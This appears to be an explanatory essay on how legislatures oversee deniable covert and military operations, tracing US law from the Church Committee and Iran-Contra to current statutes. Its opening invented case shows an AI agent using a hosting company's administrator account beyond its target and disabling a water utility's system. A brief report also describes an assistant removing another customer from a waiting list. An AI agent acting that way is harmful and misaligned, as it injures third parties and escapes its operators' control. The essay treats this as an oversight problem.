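# Oversight of deniable state operations carried out by autonomous AI agents

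## What is a deniable state operation, and what does an autonomous agent add?

A deniable state operation is an action that a government takes abroad and plans to be able to deny. Sabotage and propaganda under a false name are common examples. Such operations fit badly with democracy because voters cannot judge what they never hear about. Some democracies address this by informing a small number of officials and legislators with security clearance. This arrangement depends on somebody inside the government knowing what the operation consists of. AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal without a person approving each step, make that less certain.

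In an invented case, a militant group rents a server in a commercial data centre in another country and uses it to plan attacks on a democracy's embassies. The democracy's head of government approves a secret operation to disable the server. An officer in a cyber unit gives an AI agent the goal and some limits (no physical damage, no risk to life, finish within three days) and starts it from rented computers that nobody has linked to the government. The agent finds the server hard to break into, but the hosting company's administrator account is much easier, and the agent uses it to shut down the storage the server depends on. The server fails that night, and so does a water utility's maintenance system, which kept its data on the same storage. Nobody in the government had heard of the utility, and the officer learns what happened the next morning from the agent's log.

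The head of government has ordered a covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines this as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Everyone who uses the server can see the outage, but the government hides its part in it. In a clandestine activity, the activity itself stays hidden, whether or not its sponsor would later admit to it. The unit's operation would have been clandestine if it had copied the group's messages and left no trace. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide written for members of Congress, contrasts the tactical concealment of an activity with the strategic concealment of its sponsor. One operation can involve both, since the agent's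 first hours inside the hosting company's network are clandestine and the outage that follows is covert.

Plausible deniability means planning an operation so that a government, or a senior official, can credibly disclaim it. The rented computers serve that purpose. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, but people use the word for three different results. Engineers at the data centre may trace the intrusion to a particular unit's tools, which is a technical finding. Their foreign minister may accuse the government by name, which is a political statement. Lawyers may conclude that the government is responsible under international law. Any one of these can happen without the others. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead divides attribution into three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who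 commanded the deployment. The paper also makes a point that matters a great deal for oversight: outsiders may never settle these questions, but the state that ran the operation can always settle them for itself when it authorises the operation.

The AI agent in the story is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent very similarly and adds that an agent may hand tasks to other agents, so the number of programs at work may not be fixed in advance. The operator is the person or unit that sets the agent's goal and limits and starts it. Here the operator is the officer, not the head of government or the company that built the model.

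### Denial abroad and denial at home

When the water utility's government starts asking questions, officials of the state responsible can make two kinds of denial. The foreign ministry can deny the act to other states by saying that its country had nothing to do with the outage. The head of government can deny knowledge of the act to the legislators at home who oversee that office, by telling a closed committee session that nobody ever mentioned a water utility and that the cyber unit must have acted on its own.

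Oversight law accepts denial aimed at other countries and tries to forbid denial inside the government. The U.S. Senate committee that investigated CIA assassination plots in 1975 drew much the same line. It was willing to leave aside whether hiding the American role from other countries could be defended, but it called extending the practice to decisions inside the government "absurd". Part of its reasoning was that subordinates who want their superiors to be able to deny an operation stop telling them about it, or describe it in euphemisms. Eventually the superiors really do not know about it, or know something different from what the subordinates think they know, and any elected official among them is no longer making the decision.

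*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) quotes the scholar Gregory Treverton on the aim of early American covert action, which was to let the government argue that it, "and failing that, at least the President", had no part in the matter. Denial at home was the fallback if denial abroad failed. Cormac and Aldrich argue that denial abroad often fails, and that many operations people call covert were apparent to the target and merely unacknowledged, such as the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961 and Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. In their view, leaders carry on regardless because an open secret can still signal resolve while sparing the leader constitutional accountability for a risky operation. They acknowledge that their evidence cannot include operations whose sponsor nobody ever identified. But if they are even partly right, a leader may lose little when foreigners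 see through the denial, and the denial at home may be the more valuable of the two.

Keeping an operation secret from foreigners also limits who can oversee it. A government cannot tell its own voters without telling everyone else, so the press and the public are mostly excluded. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which does research for the US Congress, describes congressional oversight as one of the few ways the public can have confidence that intelligence activities are legal and effective. A few dozen legislators and their staff do this work on the public's behalf. If officials can deny knowledge of an operation to them as well, few other checks remain.

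### What changes when the subordinate is a program

Subordinates were exceeding vague orders long before AI agents existed. The U.S. Senate committee identified one cause as "generalized instructions", which approve a broad aim (get rid of this regime) and leave the specific acts to others. The committee warned that subordinates might take steps policymakers would have refused if asked, and that policymakers might keep their instructions vague on purpose to escape blame. A goal given to an AI agent is a generalized instruction too. The officer in the invented case specified a result and a few limits, and left the rest open because that freedom is what makes an agent useful.

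Software has also spread beyond its target before. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that the United States attributed to Russian military intelligence, did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017, according to Malik and colleagues. But a program of that kind follows written rules, and a careful reader of the code could in principle have predicted how it would spread. An agent's next step depends on what it has just found, so reading its instructions would not have revealed the water utility.

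An autonomous agent mostly changes how people come to be ignorant of an operation. In the cases that troubled the Senate committee, somebody had to arrange that ignorance, such as an aide who decided not to mention something or a superior who took care not to ask. With an agent, the head of government, the officer and the company that built the model can all truthfully say they did not know the utility would lose its system, without anyone having arranged it. Malik and colleagues describe the mechanism as a displacement in time. The decision to authorise comes before the act, and a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system did in between. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay on AI in national security, makes the related point that secrecy normally keeps overseers from knowing things that insiders understand, but with opaque AI the insiders may not fully understand their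 own decisions either. A committee can summon an officer who went too far and ask for an explanation, but an agent's operator may be unable to give one.

A government that did not know what its agent would do may still be responsible. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) borrows a principle from the law on people who act through others, under which whoever delegates authority remains responsible for foreseeable actions. Whether an action was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. It was not foreseeable that this utility would lose this system, but it surely was foreseeable that an agent told to disable a rented server might damage something else in the same building. Governments would also find it awkward to claim surprise, because the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with the US National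 Security Agency and partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. "I did not know" may therefore be true and still be a poor answer. Whether an overseer can challenge that answer depends on what the government did before the agent started and what records it kept afterwards.

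### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs four things to hold anyone to account for a secret operation. Together they can be used to test any country's rules and any operation, whether people or software carried it out.

1. A decision by an identifiable person. Somebody with the authority to order the operation ordered it, and the overseer can find out who. This comes under strain because an agent can select targets independently, so that the act which did the harm may be one that no person decided on.

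2. A description of what that person approved, covering the purpose and the limits, and precise enough to compare with what happened. An operator who cannot predict the agent's steps can describe only the goal and the boundaries, and a description loose enough to cover everything the agent might do no longer rules anything out.

3. Notice in time to matter, meaning that the overseer hears of the operation while objecting could still change it. Notice of the plan will not mention a step that nobody foresaw, and notice of the step may arrive after it has become irreversible; *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed.

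4. A record from which somebody can reconstruct events. Part of this is the authorisation record, the document showing who approved the operation, for what purpose and within what limits, and part is the log of what the agent did. The log may run to more steps than anyone can meaningfully review, a difficulty that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes for agents in general, and still not show why the agent took the one step that mattered.

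No statute sets out the test in this form, but American covert action law has a counterpart to each part. The parts can also fail separately. For example, a signature means little if the description signed would fit any operation, and a complete log is no use if no overseer may read it.

In the invented case the results are mixed. The head of government did make a decision. The description names the server and forbids physical damage but does not mention the hosting company or its other customers, so a committee could argue for a long time about whether the agent exceeded its limits or the limits were badly drawn. Notice depends on the country's rules and on whether anyone applied them before that first evening; the utility's system was down before the officer knew that the utility existed. The log will show that the agent used the administrator account, but it may not show whether the agent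 had found signs that other customers used the same storage. A committee would most want to know this, because it separates an accident from a harm that the agent had the information to avoid.

An operation could meet all four requirements and still be illegal or unwise. Just Security's essay lists the ultimate aims of oversight of classified work as lawful and effective action, accountability, and a duty to justify decisions. The four requirements are only what an overseer needs before any argument about lawfulness or wisdom can start. If an agent removes one of them, that argument may never take place.

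### Why the American rules matter most

Most of what outsiders can learn about overseeing deniable operations comes from the United States, whose rules appear to be the most detailed that any state has made public. A published statute defines covert action and specifies who must approve it and which legislators must be told. Congressional researchers publish guides to the terms, and the 1975 Senate inquiry published at length what officials had told it about shielding their superiors. Cormac and Aldrich observe that scholars also follow US executive orders and statutes when they define covert action. Other states may have equally careful rules that are classified, which outsiders cannot assess. Detailed rules also do not guarantee effective oversight. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that the laws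 giving these bodies access to secret material often also keep particular ongoing operations from them.

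## How did US law make the president answerable for covert action?

American policy required covert operations to be deniable almost from the start. In June 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, issued directive NSC 10/2, which told the CIA to run covert operations. *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a note by State Department historians, quotes the directive's requirement that planners hide the government's responsibility from "unauthorized persons" and plan operations so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The permitted methods included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for underground resistance movements.

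The definition covered denial to outsiders, but for years it was unclear who inside the government had to approve an operation. At the end of Truman's presidency, only the president and the CIA's director had authority to order or stop one. Under Eisenhower, a small committee of officials, later known as the Special Group, began approving the larger programmes, but until 1963 the CIA's director decided which projects to submit to it. The Special Group and its successor approved 163 covert actions under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. However, the CIA had undertaken several thousand projects since 1961, and the review committees considered only about 14 percent of them individually. The rest were classed as low-cost and low-risk.

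### Who ordered the assassination plots?

Frank Church's Senate committee, known as the Church Committee, condemned denial inside the government in 1975. It had set out to learn who approved the CIA's assassination plots. The committee took over 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses, according to its report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). It established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but could not establish whether any president had ordered either plot.

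The committee left open whether officials had acted without explicit authority or a president had given the order and the system of denial had hidden it, as intended. An investigator working ten or fifteen years later finds much the same ambiguous papers in either case. The system therefore also makes it hard for an innocent president to prove that there was no order.

The Castro plots show how the ambiguity built up. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, testified that he had told the agency's director, Allen Dulles, about the plan to use gangsters, but only "circumlocutiously". Bissell assumed that Dulles had spoken to the presidents in the same roundabout way. William Harvey, who later took over the plot, did not tell Dulles's successor, John McCone, about it. He said that the plan was not far enough along to mention in April 1962, and that by August he had decided to end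 it. Harvey and his superior, Richard Helms, also argued that Dulles's approval still applied under the new director, a theory that the committee called "floating" authorisation. Helms said of assassination that CIA officers felt they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

In 1970 Nixon told the CIA to keep the committee that reviewed covert action out of an attempt to provoke a coup in Chile. Mid-level officers later sent machine guns to the plotters without asking even the CIA officer in charge of the programme. The Church Committee described the review committees as "circuit breakers" that kept covert action from reaching the president. It held that a president bears ultimate responsibility for subordinates whether or not he knew what they were doing. That is a reasonable constitutional principle, but it does not identify who made the decision.

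### A finding, then prior notice

Congress had begun to change the law before the committee reported. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations other than intelligence gathering "unless and until the President finds that each such operation is important" to national security. The president also had to report each operation's nature and scope to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

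Before 1974, a subordinate who kept a covert operation from the president could claim to be protecting him. After that, keeping the president uninformed made spending on the operation illegal, because the law required the president's own determination.

The amendment had gaps, however. It applied only to the CIA. It did not require the president to write the finding down, and nobody had defined "timely". It also did not apply during declared wars or military operations under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat. The reporting requirement also made leaks more likely, because as many as eight committees could receive the reports.

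The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the recipients of covert action reports to the two intelligence committees and replaced timely reports with advance notice, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980). The Act also repealed the wartime waiver and required every agency involved in intelligence to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress borrowed from the law that had governed its oversight of atomic energy since 1946.

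The Carter administration at first wanted to keep the "timely" standard, and its agreement came with concessions. One was an amendment by Senator Daniel Inouye that let the president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit prior notice to eight congressional leaders. Another provision, which had larger consequences, required the president to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" of operations for which he had given no prior notice, and to explain why he had given none. The CIA's *Congressional Oversight* (1981) reproduces the text in force the following year. The Act thus required prior notice but set no deadline for informing the committees when the president had not given it.

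### Iran-Contra

Five years later the Reagan administration used most of these openings at once. It secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and members of the National Security Council staff passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress had cut off military aid to the Contras.

In November 1985 the CIA helped ship HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran without a presidential finding to cover its part. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, wanted one. Reagan signed a finding on 5 December, according to testimony by John Poindexter, then the new national security adviser (transcribed by Brown University). Reagan said he could not recall signing it (Los Angeles Times, 1987). According to *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, a chapter of the Independent Counsel's report on the affair, the finding was meant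 to authorise the CIA's involvement retroactively, and only one signed copy existed.

Poindexter's assistant kept the presidential finding in a safe for nearly a year. On 21 November 1986, after the arms sales had become public, the attorney general asked for the relevant documents. The assistant brought out the finding and said something like "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read it, tore it up and put it in the burn basket. Congress had created findings to tie the president to such decisions, and Poindexter, his adviser, destroyed this one because it tied the president to what looked like a plain exchange of arms for hostages.

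Reagan also took advantage of the law's lack of a deadline for notifying Congress. In another Iran finding, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), he ordered the CIA director not to report the finding to Congress "until I otherwise direct". The Senate Intelligence Committee began its inquiry only after the arms sales had become public.

No finding covered the transfer of money to the Contras. Poindexter told the congressional inquiry in July 1987, according to the Brown University transcripts, that he had decided not to ask Reagan so that he could "insulate him from the decision and provide some future deniability". He was sure that Reagan would have approved. The committees' lawyer, Arthur Liman, asked whether the president should have had the choice, given the damage that exposure could do. "That thought didn't cross my mind at the time," Poindexter answered. He was describing, as part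 of his job, the practice that the Church Committee had condemned twelve years earlier.

Poindexter had testified to Congress that Reagan did not know about the transfer. At Poindexter's own trial, the Independent Counsel writes, his lawyers tried to persuade the jury that Reagan had approved his actions, and they called the former president to testify on videotape. The two accounts were hard to reconcile, and there was no presidential document on the transfer to check them against. The jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies in April 1990, including obstructing Congress and making false statements to it. An appeals court overturned the convictions the next year, accepting his argument that the prosecution had used testimony he gave Congress under a promise of immunity. Much of what investigators learned came from computer messages. Poindexter had deleted 5,012 of them in a week, but they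 survived because White House technicians had kept the backup tapes.

### The 1991 Act and the argument about 48 hours

Congress took almost five years to turn these events into law. In January 1988 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) proposed most of the clauses now in force. Findings would have to be written, name the agencies involved, and never be retroactive. The president would have to notify at least some members of Congress within 48 hours of approving an operation. In the gravest cases, the president could limit notice to four leaders, but would have to personally reconsider that restriction every week.

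The administration's only remaining objection was to that deadline, and the bill did not become law. The Act that passed in August 1991 kept a 48-hour limit, but applied it to the time a president has to put an urgent decision in writing. When the president withholds prior notice, the Act sets no fixed deadline for telling Congress and keeps the 1974 wording, "timely". The Act also made the president responsible for ensuring that the committees are informed. Until then, the duty to report had fallen on the director of central intelligence and the agency heads, according to a congressional research memorandum posted by the privacy group EPIC.

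### What the statute requires now

The 1991 text, with later additions, is now section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president may authorise a covert action only after determining that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security, and must set this out in a written finding. If there is no time to draft a finding, officials must record the decision in writing at the time and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours. Apart from this exception, a finding may not approve any part of a covert action that has already happened, a rule the finding of December 1985 would have broken.

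The finding must name every department or agency authorised to fund the action or take a significant part in it, which makes it harder to run an operation out of an office that nobody thinks to ask about, as the National Security Council staff did in the 1980s. The finding must also state whether the president expects to use a third party that US government rules do not bind, such as another government, but it need not name that party. The Senate committee had softened this clause in 1988 so that findings would need less detail. The clause is a modest answer to what the Iran-Contra committees, quoted in a White House file at the Reagan Library, called an "off-the-shelf" covert capacity that used money Congress had not appropriated.

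A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any US statute, but the clause that sets this limit does not mention international law. A separate provision forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because this ban depends on intention, it does not clearly cover propaganda aimed at foreigners that American newspapers then repeat.

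Notice to Congress normally goes to both intelligence committees, in writing, as soon as possible after approval and before the operation starts. The statute allows two departures, which are easy to confuse:

- **Fewer readers.** In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may limit the finding to the Gang of Eight. These are the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president must give written reasons, and after 180 days must either open the finding to all members of the committees or give reasons again. In the meantime the other members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it.

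- **Later notice.** If the president gives no prior notice of either kind, he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Of the two departures, only the first leaves anyone in Congress able to object before the operation begins. The president must also record which members received each finding and when, so that neither side has to rely on memory to establish who knew.

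Operations change after approval, and the statute provides for that too. The president must report any "significant change" in an approved covert action and any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. As the Senate committee explained in 1988, an undertaking can require notice even where the finding itself needs no amendment. Suppose a finding approves the disruption of a militia's finances, and officials begin with rumours about its bankers. A later plan to break into a bank may fit the same finding, but the committees should probably hear about it first. Congress added a list of considerations in 2010. The president must consider whether the activity:

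- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires an expansion of existing authorities;
- spends significant funds or other resources;
- triggers a notice requirement under the separate law on intelligence funding;
- creates a significant risk of disclosing intelligence sources or methods;
- carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaks.

The clause on significant new steps is the law's main answer to the broad approvals that the Church Committee criticised. It would also be the hardest clause to apply to an operation run by an AI agent, because it depends on somebody recognising that a new step is significant before taking it. The factors for judging significance guide the president's decision but do not determine it.

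Agencies must report significant failures as well as plans, and must hand over any material on covert action that either committee requests for its work, including material on the legal basis. Both duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. In 2014 Congress also required a written plan for responding if a type of covert activity becomes public. The Church Committee had complained that it found little evidence that officials considered exposure. None of these duties applies to activities outside the definition of covert action, which excludes "traditional" military activities, among other things.

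### How much the committees can do with what they learn

The president must tell the members of both intelligence committees about a covert action but can proceed even if they vote against it. The 1980 Act stated that the duty to inform did not make the committees' approval a condition for starting, and that is still the case.

Secrecy weakens the objections further. Senators who oppose an arms sale can hold a public hearing, brief reporters and campaign on the issue, while a member who opposes a covert action can argue in a closed room, write to the president, or ask the committee to raise the matter with the full chamber under its secrecy rules. None of these last options involves voters. Gang of Eight notice narrows them further, because the eight may be unable to consult the colleague who knows the region best. The statute gives access to members but not to their aides, and the chamber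 leaders among the eight have many other duties.

The committees' staffs are also far smaller than the agencies they oversee, so they cannot check most of what they are told. DeVine cites accounts describing older briefings on sensitive intelligence as oral, often cursory, and given to committee leaders and one or two senior aides. Written findings are an improvement, but they are still the executive branch's own account of its plans.

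Judging by the record, the most serious weakness is that the committees depend on the people they oversee for information. The president judges whether a new step is significant. For intelligence activities other than covert action, DeVine notes, each agency decides which of its activities it must report. In Iran-Contra, the executive branch withheld a finding, destroyed another and gave Congress false statements. A stricter statute makes such conduct more clearly illegal, but it does not help a committee discover an unreported operation.

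Defenders of the system reply that it has its main effect before any committee meets. Officials who know that sceptical legislators will read a finding have reason to drop weak proposals and prepare better arguments for the rest. Outsiders can hardly test this, because abandoned proposals stay secret, but some indirect evidence supports it. A 1967 CIA memorandum cited by the State Department's historians recorded that the executive's own review committee questioned and amended the agency's proposals, and occasionally rejected them over the CIA director's protests. That committee answered to the president, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that proposals change when someone outside the agency examines them. McMahon's insistence on a signature in 1985 is better evidence about findings themselves. The requirement gave a senior CIA official a reason to demand that the president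 take responsibility, and perhaps some protection if the operation went wrong.

The defenders also point to Congress's control of funding. Agencies generally need specific authorisation from Congress for their intelligence spending, and a companion section of the U.S. Code forbids spending on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds, or on a covert action until there is a finding. Before the CIA draws on its contingency reserve for an activity, its director must notify the committees. A committee cannot veto an operation, but it can refuse to fund a second year, so an agency that expects to request money next year has reason to take the committee's objections seriously.

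The Contra case shows both the strength and the limit of Congress's power to withhold funds. Congress cut off the money, and the administration took the cut seriously enough to look for funds elsewhere. Current law closes part of that route by requiring a presidential finding before an agency spends any money available to it on covert action, whatever the source. But because budgets are annual, the threat to withhold funds has most force against a programme that needs repeated funding, and very little against an operation that ends within a week.

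## When does a secret operation count as military instead of covert action?

The CIA and an American military cyber unit could each disable the same foreign server, but Congress would learn of it in different ways. If the CIA did it, the president would have to sign a finding and would normally have to tell the intelligence committees before the operation began. If the military unit did it, the president would not need to sign a finding, and the Defense Department would tell the defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber) afterwards, either within 48 hours or at the next quarterly briefing.

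The distinction comes from the statute, which excludes "traditional" military activities and routine support for them from its definition of covert action. Lawyers often call this divide Title 10 against Title 50, after the parts of the U.S. Code that cover the armed forces and national security, respectively. The labels are convenient but loose. DeVine notes that people use them to mean chains of command, committee jurisdictions, legal powers and legal limits. The secretary of defense also holds powers under both titles, because several intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department.

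### The test Congress set in 1991

Congress added the exception in the 1991 Act but did not define it. The House and Senate negotiators explained what they meant in the conference report, the document that accompanied the final bill. The passage, which DeVine reproduces, sets four conditions:

1. Military personnel carry out the activity.
2. A US military commander directs and controls it.
3. The activity precedes and relates to hostilities involving US forces. The hostilities must be under way or anticipated, and they count as anticipated only if the president or the secretary of defense has approved the activity or the operational planning for the hostilities.
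4. The US role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government intends to acknowledge it.

The condition on acknowledgement applies to the overall operation, so a single part of it can stay secret forever. Suppose that soldiers secretly cut a country's telephone lines the night before an American invasion. Even if the government never admitted it, the act would still be a traditional military activity, because everyone would know who had invaded. This makes some sense for oversight, because legislators who can debate the invasion can also ask how the army prepared for it. If the soldiers cut the lines in a country that the United States had no plan to fight, that would be a covert action.

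The negotiators gave the most weight to who commands an operation. They wrote that they intended this to distinguish military activities from covert action, and that activities outside a military commander's direction and control should not count as military. Lending soldiers to the CIA therefore does not turn a CIA operation into a military one.

The condition on hostilities is harder to apply, since armed forces plan for many wars that never happen. For preparations made long before any fighting, the conference report relied mostly on the concept of routine support, which the Senate Intelligence Committee had explained in its report on the bill. Routine support meant things that Americans could do alone for an operation the government would later acknowledge, such as hiding radios or weapons, or renting a house from an owner who did not know its purpose. The committee did not consider it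 routine to recruit foreigners secretly, to sway a country's public opinion while hiding the American role, or to persuade foreign officials to act without their government's knowledge, all of which can change a country's politics even if no war follows.

The armed forces call much of this early work "operational preparation of the environment". In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Defense Department used the label wherever an activity had even the "slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation, and that overuse had made the distinction between military and intelligence work almost meaningless. Much of the work was spying. Spying doesn't require a finding, whoever does it, but the intelligence committees expect to oversee it. The House committee worried that these activities often escaped its scrutiny, while the defense committees had no jurisdiction over intelligence.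 It made much the same complaint in 2016.

### The bin Laden raid

On 2 May 2011, US Navy SEALs flew into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said in a television interview that it was a "Title 50" operation, which the president had commanded through him. Panetta added that "the real commander" was Vice Admiral William McRaven, according to *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (Wall, 2011). McRaven headed the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret raids.

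Under the 1991 conditions, the raid that killed Osama bin Laden looks military in almost every respect. Military personnel carried it out under Admiral William McRaven, the United States was openly fighting al-Qaeda, and President Obama announced the result on television within hours. The raid counted as covert action because CIA director Leon Panetta was in the chain of command, if only nominally. If McRaven had reported to the secretary of defense instead, the same raid could probably have gone ahead without a presidential finding.

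The executive branch treated the raid in Pakistan as covert action, although governments are more often suspected of choosing the military label to escape the rules on covert action. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) cites press reports that the special operations command, unlike the CIA, could act only with the host country's permission, so its units sometimes preferred to work under the CIA's authority. Pakistan had not given permission. If those reports are right, the executive branch's choice of label affected both which limits applied to the raid and which committees would hear of it.

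### Does the overlap leave a gap?

Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, and Wall, a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, both begin with the bin Laden raid but draw opposite lessons from it.

Chesney argues that the missions of the CIA and the military have converged, and that the law has not kept up. To promote accountability, the rules require the president to authorise certain operations personally and the executive branch to tell Congress about a wider set. Both requirements depend on telling intelligence collection, covert action and military activity apart. Chesney dates the start of the convergence to around 1980, when the military tried to rescue American hostages from Iran. Special operations commanders concluded that no agency could supply the spying and secret logistics such a mission needed, and the military began trying to develop its own. After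 2001 the CIA turned increasingly to lethal force, the special operations command expanded, and the two ran operations together.

Chesney argues that this leaves too little control over who approves an unacknowledged military operation. The president or the secretary of defense must approve an operation that prepares for a future open conflict, but neither has to if the conflict has already begun. That exemption is reasonable on a battlefield, where commanders make such decisions every day, but it also covers a secret operation in a third country where nobody is fighting. Robert Gates, as defense secretary, reportedly insisted on higher-level approval for lethal operations away from the battlefield. Chesney wanted Congress to write that policy into law and preferably extend it to all unacknowledged military operations outside combat zones.

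Chesney also found that Congress received too little notice. The War Powers Resolution requires a report when forces are sent into likely hostilities, but the Obama administration had interpreted "hostilities" so narrowly in the case of Libya that much secret activity might never require one. He concluded that the rules might not cover even the unacknowledged use of lethal force in a country that had not consented to it.

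Wall thinks the legal problem is largely imaginary. In his view, the two titles create authorities that are "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive", and an operation under military command, ordered by the secretary of defense, is a military operation however closely it resembles the CIA's work. He cites Michael Hayden, who told senators in 2006, as the nominee to lead the CIA, that military and CIA activities might be "indistinguishable to the naked eye" although their orders and authority came from different places. Wall regards that resemblance as an ordinary problem of coordination, while Chesney treats it as a danger.

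Wall thinks many complaints presented as legal are really about policy. Some people want to keep soldiers' reputations clear of espionage, and some officials want to protect their agency's budget and territory. He sees the remaining dispute as one over which committees should oversee what. He argues that the intelligence committees mistakenly assume a secret operation falls under their oversight, and that Congress should replace its "antiquated" division of oversight.

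Wall's rule has the advantage that an order from the secretary identifies a responsible official. But the order can make an operation lawful without anybody in Congress knowing about it. When the two articles appeared, Congress had not yet enacted any of the military reporting duties described below, so Chesney had the better argument on that point.

Wall and Chesney are closer on jurisdiction than they look. In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to extend its oversight to unacknowledged military activity outside countries where American forces were openly fighting. The Pentagon and both Armed Services committees defeated the attempt, which supports Wall's view that committee jurisdiction was a large part of the dispute. Chesney wanted to revive the proposal but send the notices to the Armed Services committees. For the most sensitive cases, he would have allowed notice to a small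 group like the Gang of Eight, enlarged to twelve with the committees' senior lawyers to give the legislators some expert help.

### How Congress moved cyber and information operations to the military side

By 2010, according to press reports that Chesney cites, the CIA regarded some online attacks as covert action and therefore its own work, while the military considered them part of its campaign against terrorists. Justice Department lawyers drafted an opinion that avoided deciding whether attacks outside battle zones were covert action. Chesney proposed that Congress confirm the military's power to attack computer networks in defence or under an authorisation to use force, and require timely notice of attacks with significant consequences outside a combat zone. Congress later passed measures close to both proposals, and confirmed a broader power to act than he had suggested.

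The 1991 conditions suit cyber operations badly because much of the activity takes place between countries that are not fighting, and the governments involved rarely plan to acknowledge it. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) describes the military as continuously engaged below the threshold of armed conflict. It argues that the old line between preparing for military operations and collecting intelligence does not fit cyber operations either, presumably because the same break-in can serve both purposes.

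In August 2018 Congress amended what is now section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, so that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity rather than covert action. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities or in places where no hostilities are occurring.

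The word "clandestine" is misleading here because it normally describes an activity that is itself hidden. Section 394 applies it to an operation conducted in secrecy with the intent that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The covert action statute uses almost the same wording for the government's role. A deniable attack that causes a visible outage could probably meet both definitions, but the law treats it as military if the armed forces carry it out under section 394.

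Section 394 keeps only part of the 1991 test. The operation must still be military, and the president or the secretary of defense must authorise it. It must also have one of several purposes, such as deterring or defending against malicious cyber activity, or carrying out an approved military plan. But the plan no longer has to anticipate hostilities, because section 394 also accepts one "as directed by the President or the Secretary". The operation also no longer has to belong to a larger one that the government will acknowledge. A secret cyber operation may therefore lack the partial accountability that could come from supporting an open war, because the public may never hear about anything it supports.

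The older test still governs physical operations. If American soldiers broke into a foreign data centre and smashed a server, with no hostilities under way or planned, the president would probably need to sign a finding, whereas the secretary's authorisation could be enough for them to disable the same server over the internet. Congress has also used section 394 for purposes far from war. In December 2023 it allowed the Defense Department to conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organisations involved in smuggling and trafficking across the border.

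In December 2019, Congress made the same change for information operations, which include efforts to influence what people abroad believe or do. Section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020, which appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, classes clandestine military operations "in the information environment" as traditional military activities. It lists influence among their permitted purposes, even where there are no hostilities.

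This was arguably the bigger departure, because secret propaganda had been a standard form of covert action since 1948. The Senate Intelligence Committee had used hidden efforts to sway foreign opinion as an example of support that was not routine. After 2019, the military could carry out such efforts without a finding.

The practical argument for both changes is that a force in daily contact with foreign hackers and propagandists should not have to wait for the president, but this is weaker than it sounds because one presidential finding can cover a whole programme. The old test did leave officers unsure which rules applied to them, and Congress removed much of that doubt. But it also let the secretary of defense approve deniable acts that might otherwise have needed the president's signature. Overseers can still identify who made the decision, though that person may now be one level below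 the president.

### What the military must report

Congress attached reporting duties to these powers, and it had already created other reporting duties for raids and strikes. In the table, "after" means after the operation unless otherwise noted.

| Provision | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 130f | A lethal or capture operation against specific people, an operation in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, or the rescue of a person held by hostile foreign forces | Written notice within 48 hours after | Defense committees |
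| Section 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation | Written notice within 48 hours after | Defense committees |
| Section 396 | The use as a weapon of a cyber capability that a military department has approved for that use under international law | Written notice within 48 hours after the use | Defense committees |
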